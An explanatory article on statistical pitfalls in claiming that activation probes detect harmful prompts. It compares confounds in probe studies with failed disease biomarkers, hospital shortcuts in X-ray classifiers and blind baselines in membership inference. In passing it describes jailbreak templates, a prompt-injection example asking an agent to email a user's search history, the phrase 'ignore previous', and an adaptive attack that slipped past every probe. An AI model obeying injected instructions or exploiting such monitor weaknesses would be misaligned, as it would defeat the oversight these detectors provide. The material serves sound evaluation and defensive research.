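# Statistical pitfalls when claiming that model activations distinguish harmful inputs

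## What it means to say that activations distinguish harmful inputs

Activation-based detection uses a language model's internal state to spot harmful use. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on these activations without changing the model. If activations for harmful prompts differ consistently from those for harmless ones, a probe can learn the difference and flag a harmful prompt before the model starts to answer. This consistent difference is called an activation signature.

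Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little to the cost of running it, whereas a second language model that checks every conversation can double that cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that led the company to deploy probes against cyber-attack requests in its public Gemini models.

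Published scores are often very high. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak, a collection of attack prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper concludes that "safety-relevant information already lives in LLM hidden states" (hidden states are activations). Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on which prompts were in the test. If the harmful and harmless prompts differ in length, punctuation, vocabulary or data source, those differences alone can produce a near-perfect score.

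### What counts as a harmful input

"Harmful inputs" can include both harmful requests and jailbreaks. A harmful request asks outright for something the model should not supply. For example, AdvBench, a widely used collection, includes a request for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. A jailbreak usually wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play between two bots or a declaration that the model has no rules. The harmful request is called the base request, and the reusable text around it is the attack template.

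Applications often paste untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, into a prompt that a trusted party wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, and the instructions may look innocent. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of detectors for all of these attacks, gives the example of an online shop's product data containing a request to email the user's search history to some address. The same request would be ordinary if the user had typed it. There is no particular reason to expect a detector that has found something common to firearms questions to flag this request, and a single score pooled over all kinds of attack can hide a complete failure on one of them.

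### How a detector study runs

The researcher starts with a collection of harmful prompts and a collection of harmless ones, and usually accepts the labels that come with them. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used ten prompts from each of 55 subcategories of harm, and ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as the safe baseline. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted detectors to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 prompts from Alpaca.

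The model then processes every prompt, and the researcher saves the activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a common subject of these studies, has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A 50-token prompt therefore yields 1,600 vectors, or about 6.5 million numbers. Most studies reduce these to one vector per prompt. Fomin used the last layer's activation at the last token of the user's message, a popular choice because that activation can draw on all the earlier tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight tokens. For the main analysis, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens in the prompt.

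Next comes the classifier. Write x for the activation and d for the number of its coordinates. A linear probe has one weight per coordinate and an offset b, and its score is

s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means direction is simpler still. It needs only the mean activation of each class, μ_harmful and μ_harmless:

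w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖, with b = 0

The double bars stand for the length of the vector, so w has length one, and the score is the projection of x onto that direction. For example, with two coordinates, if the harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and w is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean scores 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9. A new prompt with activation (3, 3) scores 4.2, slightly on the harmful side. A prompt at (7, 0) also scores 4.2, although it is far from (3, 3). A linear probe's score doesn't change when the activation moves at right angles to w, so two inputs that the model processes very differently can get the same score.

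The researcher still has to pick a layer, typically by trying all of them and keeping the one that does best on a separate validation set. Llorente-Saguer used 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to choose the layer.

The probe then scores held-out prompts, which were not used to fit it or to choose the layer. This step is necessary because, with 200 training prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training prompts perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the activations distinguish harmful inputs.

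Acting on a score also requires a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) look for a jailbreak signature layer by layer and act on a layer when its classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7.

### AUROC and error rates

The usual summary of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Scoring prompts at random would give 0.5 on average. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, an article on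 clinical diagnosis, recounts that Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that this area is equivalent to the statistic of the Wilcoxon rank test.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or replacing s with p does not change it. Computing it therefore requires no choice of threshold, but a working detector needs one. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. In the example, a threshold of 0.65 gives a true-positive rate of 2/3 and no false positives. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three harmful prompts but also flags one of the three harmless ones. The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, plots this trade-off over all thresholds.

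Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can catch quite different shares of harmful prompts at the threshold someone would use in practice. Llorente-Saguer compared a difference-of-means direction with one tuned directly for ranking. Their average AUROCs over 12 models were 0.975 and 0.982. With the false positive rate held to 1%, the difference-of-means direction caught 71% of harmful prompts and the tuned one caught 80%.

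### Separation, generalisation and use

A high AUROC can appear in support of three different claims, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend.

The weakest claim is that a classifier can use activations to tell two particular collections of prompts apart. This establishes little, because the same is true of many pairs of collections that have nothing to do with harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an early-layer probe that was meant to detect harm but in large part detected topic. It separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866.

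A stronger claim is that the detector generalises to new inputs, from people who did not write the benchmark and do not follow its conventions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes with over 98% held-out accuracy fell sharply in performance on datasets they had not seen. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a mid-layer probe with an AUROC of 0.933 that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences. Even without an attacker, real traffic is harder to classify than most benchmarks. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out that harmful assistance and legitimate analysis can concern the same material, so a probe that ranks a broad harmful collection above a broad harmless one may still not distinguish a malware author from a malware analyst.

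The strongest claim is that the model represents harm as such and that its behaviour depends on that representation. Even a high probe score cannot establish this. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so they may contain information about anything in the prompt, even its final punctuation mark, and a probe can use information that the rest of the network ignores. Kadali and Papalexakis decline to treat high separability as evidence that a layer causes jailbreak behaviour.

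Evidence that a model uses a direction in its activations comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation during the computation and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Llorente-Saguer summarises two such results. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction whose removal stopped models from refusing and whose insertion made them refuse harmless prompts. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues showed by steering models that harmfulness and refusal are separable signals at different token positions. These results are causal evidence that models contain and use safety-related directions, but that evidence does not automatically apply to a direction found by another probe. On the same layer of the same models, Llorente-Saguer obtained directions about 73° apart by summarising each prompt's activations in two different ways, and both directions detected harmful prompts well.

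### Why a held-out score supports only separation

Most studies randomly split the same collections of prompts into training and held-out sets. This protects against memorisation but not against confounds, which are properties other than harm that differ between the harmful and harmless examples and can produce the score.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network learned to sort them and did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to sort by location. No test on pictures with the old arrangement could have revealed this, since sorting by location and sorting by shape give the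 same answers there. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that scored well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly poorly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

A shortcut is a confound that a classifier has learned to rely on. Anyone can look for confounds in the data without running a model, but finding one does not prove that a particular classifier relies on it.

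A random split does little to reveal that a score comes from a superficial difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose 96% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones end in a particular punctuation mark. A rule that looks only at the last character has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.96 − 0.04)/2 = 0.96, counting ties as half. A random split keeps those percentages roughly the same in the training and held-out sets, so the rule scores about 0.96 on both. Ten times as many prompts from the same two collections would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal its cause.

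Llorente-Saguer noticed that final punctuation alone almost perfectly separates AdvBench from Alpaca, the two collections that supplied the training data, and stripped it from every prompt before recording activations. The detectors still scored well on an evaluation set that included three collections not used to fit them. A confound in the raw data is therefore a reason to test detectors with it removed, and they sometimes still perform well.

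Harmful and harmless prompts often come from different datasets, which is a harder problem to fix than a stray punctuation mark. If every dataset in a benchmark is wholly harmful or wholly harmless, the source of a prompt determines its label. A classifier can then predict the label from anything that reveals the source, such as an email header, a house style of phrasing or a typical length. When a dataset contains both labels, knowing the source still helps unless the mix is even. In Fomin's benchmark, one dataset is about 95% malicious, so answering "malicious" for every prompt that looks as if it came from that dataset is right about 95% of the time.

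Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's main evaluation, six are wholly malicious and five wholly benign. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset from the activations was right 89% of the time, so a probe could use the source dataset as a shortcut to the label. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when they were tested on a dataset absent from their training data. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts caused the fall. Accuracy also dropped on datasets that mix both labels, and removing the features that looked like shortcuts hardly changed the score.

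### An imaginary study

Suppose a team puts 50 harmful requests into each of 10 attack templates to make 500 harmful prompts, and collects 500 ordinary prompts from a public log of chat conversations as the harmless class. It records the activation at the last token in each of 32 layers. It then randomly splits the prompts into 800 for training and 200 for testing, with the classes balanced, and fits a logistic regression at every layer. The classifier at the best layer has a test AUROC of 0.99, and the team claims to have found an activation signature of harmful intent.

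The calculation may be correct. The test set has 100 prompts of each class, which gives 10,000 pairs, and the probe ranked 9,900 of them correctly. The team has shown that the probe separates its two collections of prompts.

But the collections differ in much more than harm. Every harmful prompt contains one of ten fixed wrappers, and no harmless prompt does. The wrappers probably also make the harmful prompts longer. The 500 harmful prompts contain only 50 distinct requests, so almost every harmful prompt in the test set has close variants in the training set. The team also chose the layer with the best test score out of 32. A probe could reach 0.99 here either by detecting only the ten wrappers or by finding a real representation of harm.

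All the harmful prompts in the data use a template, and none of the harmless ones do. The team therefore can't tell from these 1,000 prompts whether its probe would flag a harmful request without a template, or whether it would let through a question about cake recipes placed in one of the ten templates.

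## How false signatures arose in disease biomarkers and privacy tests

Around 2000, medical researchers were in much the same position as the imaginary team, because new instruments let them measure thousands of proteins or genes in a single sample of blood or tissue. Some published patterns that seemed to identify disease almost perfectly. Statisticians then reanalysed the data and found that the patterns could have come from how the researchers had collected, handled or selected it.

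### A blood test for ovarian cancer

More than 80% of ovarian cancer patients are diagnosed at a late stage, when about 35% survive for five years, compared with over 90% of those diagnosed at stage I. In a February 2002 *Lancet* paper, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues described a blood test that seemed to detect the disease at every stage.

The researchers used a mass spectrometer, which sorts the molecules in a sample by mass-to-charge ratio and records the signal strength at each ratio. Every blood sample produced about 15,000 readings. A search algorithm tried small sets of readings on samples from 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without, kept the sets that separated the groups best, and recombined them until one set of five readings separated the groups completely. The researchers then tested this pattern on 116 new samples, hiding the diagnoses from the people who ran the machine.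 It identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and classed 63 of the 66 other samples as not cancer.

The study had a held-out test set and blinded operators. Petricoin and colleagues also expected their search to exclude instrument noise, because noise would not help tell the groups apart. This reasoning holds only if the noise is the same in both groups.

The algorithm could classify a sample as "cancer", "unaffected" or "new cluster", which meant that the sample resembled neither group. Seventeen of the controls had other conditions, such as fibroids or sinusitis, and came from a different clinic from the rest. Oddly, the algorithm put sixteen of them in the new cluster. The researchers counted these as correct because the algorithm had not called them cancer.

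The group put its data from this and two later experiments on a public website. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, plotted all 216 samples from the first experiment side by side. The 16 odd samples looked quite different from the others, while the cancer and healthy samples looked much alike. In the second experiment, the group had run the same blood on a different type of chip, the coated plate that holds the sample. There the 16 did not stand out, and their readings from the first experiment closely resembled the readings from the second. Baggerly and colleagues inferred that the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through the first experiment, perhaps by switching chips. The group had reported in *The Lancet* that cases and controls ran intermingled on the same chips.

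The third experiment used new blood samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 without. Baggerly and colleagues found that two readings, at ratios of 2.79 and 245.2, were enough to separate all 253 samples with a straight line. Both readings lie in a region where the machine records mostly noise, and no biological difference could explain the one at 2.79. Chance could not plausibly explain perfect separation of so many samples, so the laboratory had most likely processed the two groups differently.

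The original investigators objected that readings at such low ratios are unreliable, that the samples had been in random order, and that small molecules might carry real information about cancer. In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) replied that the investigators' website now described the samples in the third experiment as not randomised. Baggerly and colleagues agreed that nobody should diagnose cancer from the noise region, but they had used it as a negative test. A classifier should fail there, and if it succeeds, something other than the disease separates the groups and probably affects the other readings too.

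Another group had meanwhile reported an apparent replication. It had chosen 18 readings using the second experiment, and these perfectly separated cancer patients from healthy women in the third. But Baggerly and colleagues pointed out that 18 readings picked at random also separated them almost perfectly. Worse, 13 of the 18 chosen readings had changed direction between the experiments, so that they were higher in cancer patients in one and higher in healthy women in the other. A high score on a second dataset is weak support for a signature if the directions of its readings have to be reversed to get that score.

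*Lessons from controversy* (2005), a commentary on the dispute, reports that doubts about a screening test's reliability delayed plans to sell it by early 2004. Baggerly and colleagues blamed the design of the experiments, not mass spectrometry, and recommended running samples in random order and withholding the diagnosis from everyone who handles them. They also admitted that they would probably have supported publishing the first dataset, based on how well it separated the groups.

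### When batch and class coincide

Batch effects are systematic differences between samples handled at different times or places. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) measured how much these effects can distort results. They took real gene measurements from a clinical trial and assigned the samples to two groups at random, so no gene truly differed between the groups. They then added an artificial batch effect and varied how closely batch and group coincided.

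For each arrangement, they estimated the error rate by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. The estimated error was close to 50% when both groups were spread evenly over the batches, as it should be when the groups don't really differ. It fell to zero when each group was confined to its own batch. On new data without the batch effect, the error was about 50% in every case. All four types of classifier they tried behaved similarly.

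They also tried ComBat, a standard method for removing batch effects. Cross-validation remained too optimistic when batch and group partly coincided, and often became far too pessimistic when they coincided fully. The pessimism arises because the correction gives each gene the same average in both batches, and therefore in both groups. If a gene's average is zero in a group of ten samples, and the eight used for training average +0.1, the two left for testing must average −0.4. The classifier learns that high values indicate this group and is then tested on samples with low values.

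In simulations where some genes really differed between the groups, cross-validation still gave accurate estimates as long as the confounding was mild, and ComBat improved the classifiers.

*Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes a real example of this problem, a blood test in which the hospital of origin clearly affected the measurements. Correcting for this effect reduced the classifiers' performance. The researchers then ran a blinded test on 37 new patients and 36 controls, following the same laboratory protocol. The two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54, and both confidence intervals included 0.5, the value expected by chance. To avoid this problem, *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging all the batches and splitting them at random.

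### Choosing genes before the test

Early gene studies often had only a few dozen tissue samples. Researchers would pick the genes that differed most between patients and controls, then build a classifier from those genes alone. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that this produces falsely low error rates when researchers pick the genes using all the samples. The test samples have then already influenced the classifier, and cross-validating afterwards does not remove that influence.

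Suppose a study measures 5,000 genes in five patients and five healthy people, and every measurement is pure noise. For each gene, there are 252 equally likely ways to choose which five of the ten people have the highest readings. Two of these separate the groups perfectly, because the top five are either all patients or all healthy. So about one gene in 126, or about 40 of the 5,000, will separate the groups perfectly by luck.

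A researcher who picks those 40 genes can leave out one person at a time, train on the other nine, and classify the tenth correctly almost every time, because the tenth person's readings helped determine which genes were picked. If the researcher leaves the person out first and picks genes using only the other nine, accuracy drops to about chance. When Ambroise and McLachlan made this correction on two published datasets, classifiers that used only a few genes no longer had an error rate of zero.

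*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a later paper on gene selection, distinguishes this error from a milder one, in which researchers pick several gene sets using only the training samples but then keep the set that scores best on the validation samples. That set's score is too high because the researchers used those samples to choose it. The imaginary team made the same mistake with its 32 layers.

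### Random gene sets that predict survival

A signature can also pass a correctly run statistical test and still mean little if almost any signature would pass. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet and colleagues (2011) collected 47 published gene signatures for breast cancer. Researchers had reported links between most of these signatures and patients' outcomes, usually to argue that the genes played some part in the disease. Venet and colleagues compared each signature with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size.

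Of the 47 signatures, 42 were associated with outcome, but 11 had a weaker association than the typical random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets. The comparison also included signatures from research on laughter after meals and on social defeat in mice. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* links the success of random sets to genes involved in cell proliferation. A random set can therefore track how fast a tumour is growing without containing anything specific to the theory being tested.

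The usual test compares a signature's score with a null, the distribution of scores expected without the claimed signal. A null of no association was the wrong choice here because most sets of genes outperform it.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which presents its own signature, raises several objections to the work of Venet and colleagues. Three of their unrelated signatures had only modest hazard ratios, between 1.8 and 2.4 (the hazard ratio compares the rate of deaths or relapses in two groups). They counted associations in either direction, although a biological theory predicts one direction, and they tested these three signatures on a single group of patients, whereas a real signature should also work on other groups. This last objection is a good reason to require more than one dataset. In the same paper, signatures tuned on one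 group of patients reached hazard ratios above 20 but were useless on others. However, the objection does not validate the published signatures that did worse than random sets of the same size.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

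Because the rates differ so much, the hospital alone predicts pneumonia well. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, and 20.1% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set for a rule of this kind, which uses no information about the lungs.

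A neural network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from both, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Much of the pooled score therefore came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. On X-rays from Indiana, the network scored 0.815. A separate network identified the hospital in more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the metal token would not have solved the problem.

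To test this explanation, the researchers drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate the same and changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance made the network look much better at detecting pneumonia, although it probably made it worse. Indiana's scores are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise in the internal score is enough to show that the network could exploit the imbalance.

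Researchers repeated the mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that detectors for the disease relied on confounds in chest X-rays and failed at new hospitals. They warned that testing on external data is not enough to rule out shortcuts. A detector that relies on a confound will still pass if the new hospital's data has the same confound.

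One response is to search the data for shortcuts before training a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers built to respond to one image property each, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a detector could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

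### Guessing what a language model was trained on

The closest precedent involving language models is membership inference, the attempt to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted material or to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. A simple attack measures how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that it will better predict text it was trained on.

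Testing an attack requires texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not. Developers often keep their training data secret, so researchers assembled both sets afterwards. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to classify the texts in eight such datasets without using the model. On WikiMIA, they looked for dates in each text and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this rule caught 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier that used only the words in each text caught 94.7%.

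The blind methods won on all eight datasets, including some whose creators had worked hard to make the two sets alike:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
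| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

In the Gutenberg dataset, link formatting can reveal membership, although the age of the text should reveal little because all the books were first published between 1850 and 1910. Project Gutenberg added the members to its website before February 2019 and the non-members later, and in between, it changed the ending of its links from .htm to .html. Without such formatting, the blind classifier identified 16.6% of members, slightly fewer than the published attack.

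LAION-MI is a set of image captions whose non-members were machine-translated into English. The captions were then selected so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. The translation model never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so a caption containing one had to be a member. These characters were rare even among members, but identifying a few members this way matters a lot when the measure allows only 1% false positives.

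Some of the blind classifiers' margins over the attacks are tiny, and the BookMIA result depends partly on authors who appear in both the training and test data. When Das and colleagues kept each author on one side of the split, the blind AUROC fell to 0.803, below the best attack. If an attack loses to a blind classifier, its score is no evidence that it learns anything from the model, because someone could get the same score without the model. The attack may still learn something, but the score doesn't show it. Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models whose developers split the data at random before training, so that a blind classifier can do no better than chance.

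### The same errors in activation studies

Each of these mistakes has a counterpart in research on harmful prompts.

| Error | Form in an activation study | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory processes the two groups differently | Harmful and harmless prompts reach the model with different system prompts or chat formatting | Use one procedure for both, and run a negative test |
| Source coincides with class | Harmful prompts come from attack collections, harmless ones from chat logs | Take both classes from each source, and test on new sources |
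| Test samples help to choose the genes | Test prompts help to choose the layer, token or coordinates | Make every choice on training data |
| Random gene sets also predict the outcome | Random directions in the activations also separate the prompts | Compare the probe with random directions |
| A blind classifier matches the attack | A text-only baseline matches the probe | Report both scores on the same split |

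Language models have a counterpart to the mass spectrometer's noise region. In models such as Llama, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt starts with the same system prompt, the activations there can't contain anything about the user's request, so the procedure is faulty if a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts at those tokens.

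Confounds are easier to control in activation studies than in medicine. A doctor cannot produce the same patient on the same day in the same ward without pneumonia, but a researcher can easily rewrite prompts to create harmful requests without a template and harmless questions inside one, the combinations that the imaginary team lacked. Rewriting can also introduce a new confound, as the translated captions in LAION-MI did. If a language model rewrites only the harmless prompts, a probe may learn to recognise that model's writing style.

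A medical shortcut that happens to hold at every hospital may keep working for years, but an attacker whose prompt is blocked can reword it.

If texts are randomly split into training data and held-out data, nothing in a text reveals which group it belongs to, so a text-only classifier that reliably beats chance exposes a flaw in the dataset. But harm is partly visible in the words. A classifier that reacts to "firearm" and "illegally" has picked up something relevant, even if it would also flag a question about gun law. A text-only AUROC of 0.9 therefore doesn't show that a harmful-prompt dataset is flawed, but it does mean that a probe's AUROC of 0.99 should be compared with 0.9 rather than with chance.

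## Measure how well the classes separate without the model

Before attributing a probe's score to the model's activations, a researcher should measure how well a classifier separates the same prompts without those activations. This usually takes a few minutes on a laptop and needs no access to the model. The classifiers range from a character count to a second language model, and the conclusion depends on which of them the probe beats.

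The comparison is fair only if the baseline and the probe are trained on the same prompts and tested on the same prompts. Tsatsos fitted the same kind of logistic regression to word counts for the baseline and to activations for the probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions in activations that are supposed to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. A word-count classifier scored very well on the same collection of prompts, but Noël did not claim that it beat the directions, because only the classifier had been trained on labelled prompts from that collection.

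### Length

The simplest baseline ranks prompts by character count. The researcher only has to use the training prompts to decide whether longer or shorter prompts should count as harmful.

Length can separate the classes even in carefully matched collections. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same theme. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. With that difference of about two words, length alone has an AUROC of 0.654. Other researchers often reuse the harmful and harmless instructions from Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal. Those are less well matched, and Noël found that length alone has an AUROC of 0.799 on them.

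Suppose that in the imaginary study, 80 of the 100 harmful test prompts are long, but only 20 of the 100 harmless ones are. A flag that records only whether a prompt is long or short ranks a pair correctly when the harmful prompt is long and the harmless one is short, which happens in 80 × 80 = 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs. It ranks 20 × 20 = 400 pairs the wrong way round. The other 3,200 pairs are ties and count half. The flag's AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

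Within each length group, every pair is a tie, so the flag scores exactly 0.5. This suggests a way to remove the effect of length from any detector's score. The stratified AUROC is the share of pairs that the detector ranks correctly when both prompts come from the same group, again counting ties as half. If group g has m_g harmful prompts, n_g harmless prompts and an AUROC of A_g, then

stratified AUROC = Σ m_g n_g A_g / Σ m_g n_g

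The team's probe had an AUROC of 0.99, so it misranked 100 of the 10,000 pairs. Even if all 100 were among the 3,200 pairs of similar length, its stratified AUROC would be 3,100 / 3,200, or about 0.97. The long/short flag therefore can't explain the probe's score. The flag could explain most of a lower score, such as 0.85. A probe with that AUROC misranks 1,500 pairs, and if all of them were among the 3,200, its stratified AUROC would be 1,700 / 3,200, or about 0.53.

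Two groups are too few for real data, because prompts within the "long" group still differ in length. Narrower groups reduce that variation, but they leave fewer pairs to compare, which makes the estimate noisier.

Stratifying can also show that a length difference hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues replaced letters in the JailbreakBench prompts with Cyrillic lookalikes and measured how much more often four models refused the harmful prompts than the harmless ones. Matching the prompts on length changed the difference in refusal rates by at most 0.024, even though length separates the two sets.

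### Formatting and position

The next baseline adds other counts, such as line breaks, capital letters, question marks and quotation marks. The last character of the prompt is a useful feature, since final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly.

In longer interactions, position in the conversation can predict the label. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes meant to detect injected instructions in what an AI agent reads. It used AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, messaging and travel applications in which the agent calls tools to, for example, open an email or a file. The usual test of such probes takes its positive examples from moments when the agent has just read an injection, and its negatives from other moments in the same attacked runs.

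Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers. Four describe the position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all the tool outputs together. This baseline scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in applications that had supplied training data and between 0.91 and 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

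Position alone gave a score of 0.80 to 0.86, and length added most of the rest, because an injection usually makes the tool output longer. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection, the seven numbers scored only 0.65 to 0.75. They also cite a study by Li and colleagues of a web-browsing agent that uses text and images, in which a baseline of this kind had a perfect score.

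These cues exist because AgentDojo places injections at predictable moments, which an attacker on the open internet has no reason to do. A monitor that relied on the step number could do very well on the benchmark and fail in use.

### Words and characters

Most text-only baselines count words. A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and learns one weight for each word in the vocabulary. It can be extended to count n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words or characters. Word pairs capture phrases such as "ignore previous", and character n-grams capture spellings and parts of words.

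Raw counts give too much influence to words that occur everywhere. The usual correction is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, the value of a word in a prompt is

tf × ln(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the prompt, N is the number of training prompts and df is the number of those that contain the word. Suppose that, of 1,000 training prompts, 950 contain "the" and 10 contain "firearm". One occurrence of "the" is worth ln(1,000/950), or about 0.05, and one occurrence of "firearm" is worth ln(1,000/10), or about 4.6. A logistic regression then learns from the training labels how strongly each word counts towards "harmful". Software packages vary the formula slightly.

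These classifiers can do remarkably well. On the instructions from Arditi and colleagues, Noël's bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 0.993.

Inspecting the words with the largest weights can show what the classifier relies on. The 2025 paper *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* found that explicit references to corporate policy and to the developers' alignment goals were prominent in jailbreaks. These words are part of the attack, although an ordinary employee might use them too. In Noël's collection of "testing" and "deployment" prompts, where bag-of-words also scored 0.993, the most informative words were "choice", "choices" and "would" for testing and "write", "message" and "me" for deployment. The test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests, so the classifier could separate them by recognising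 the question format.

In the imaginary study, a TF-IDF classifier would almost certainly score close to 1.00, because any wording unique to one of the ten wrappers reveals the label.

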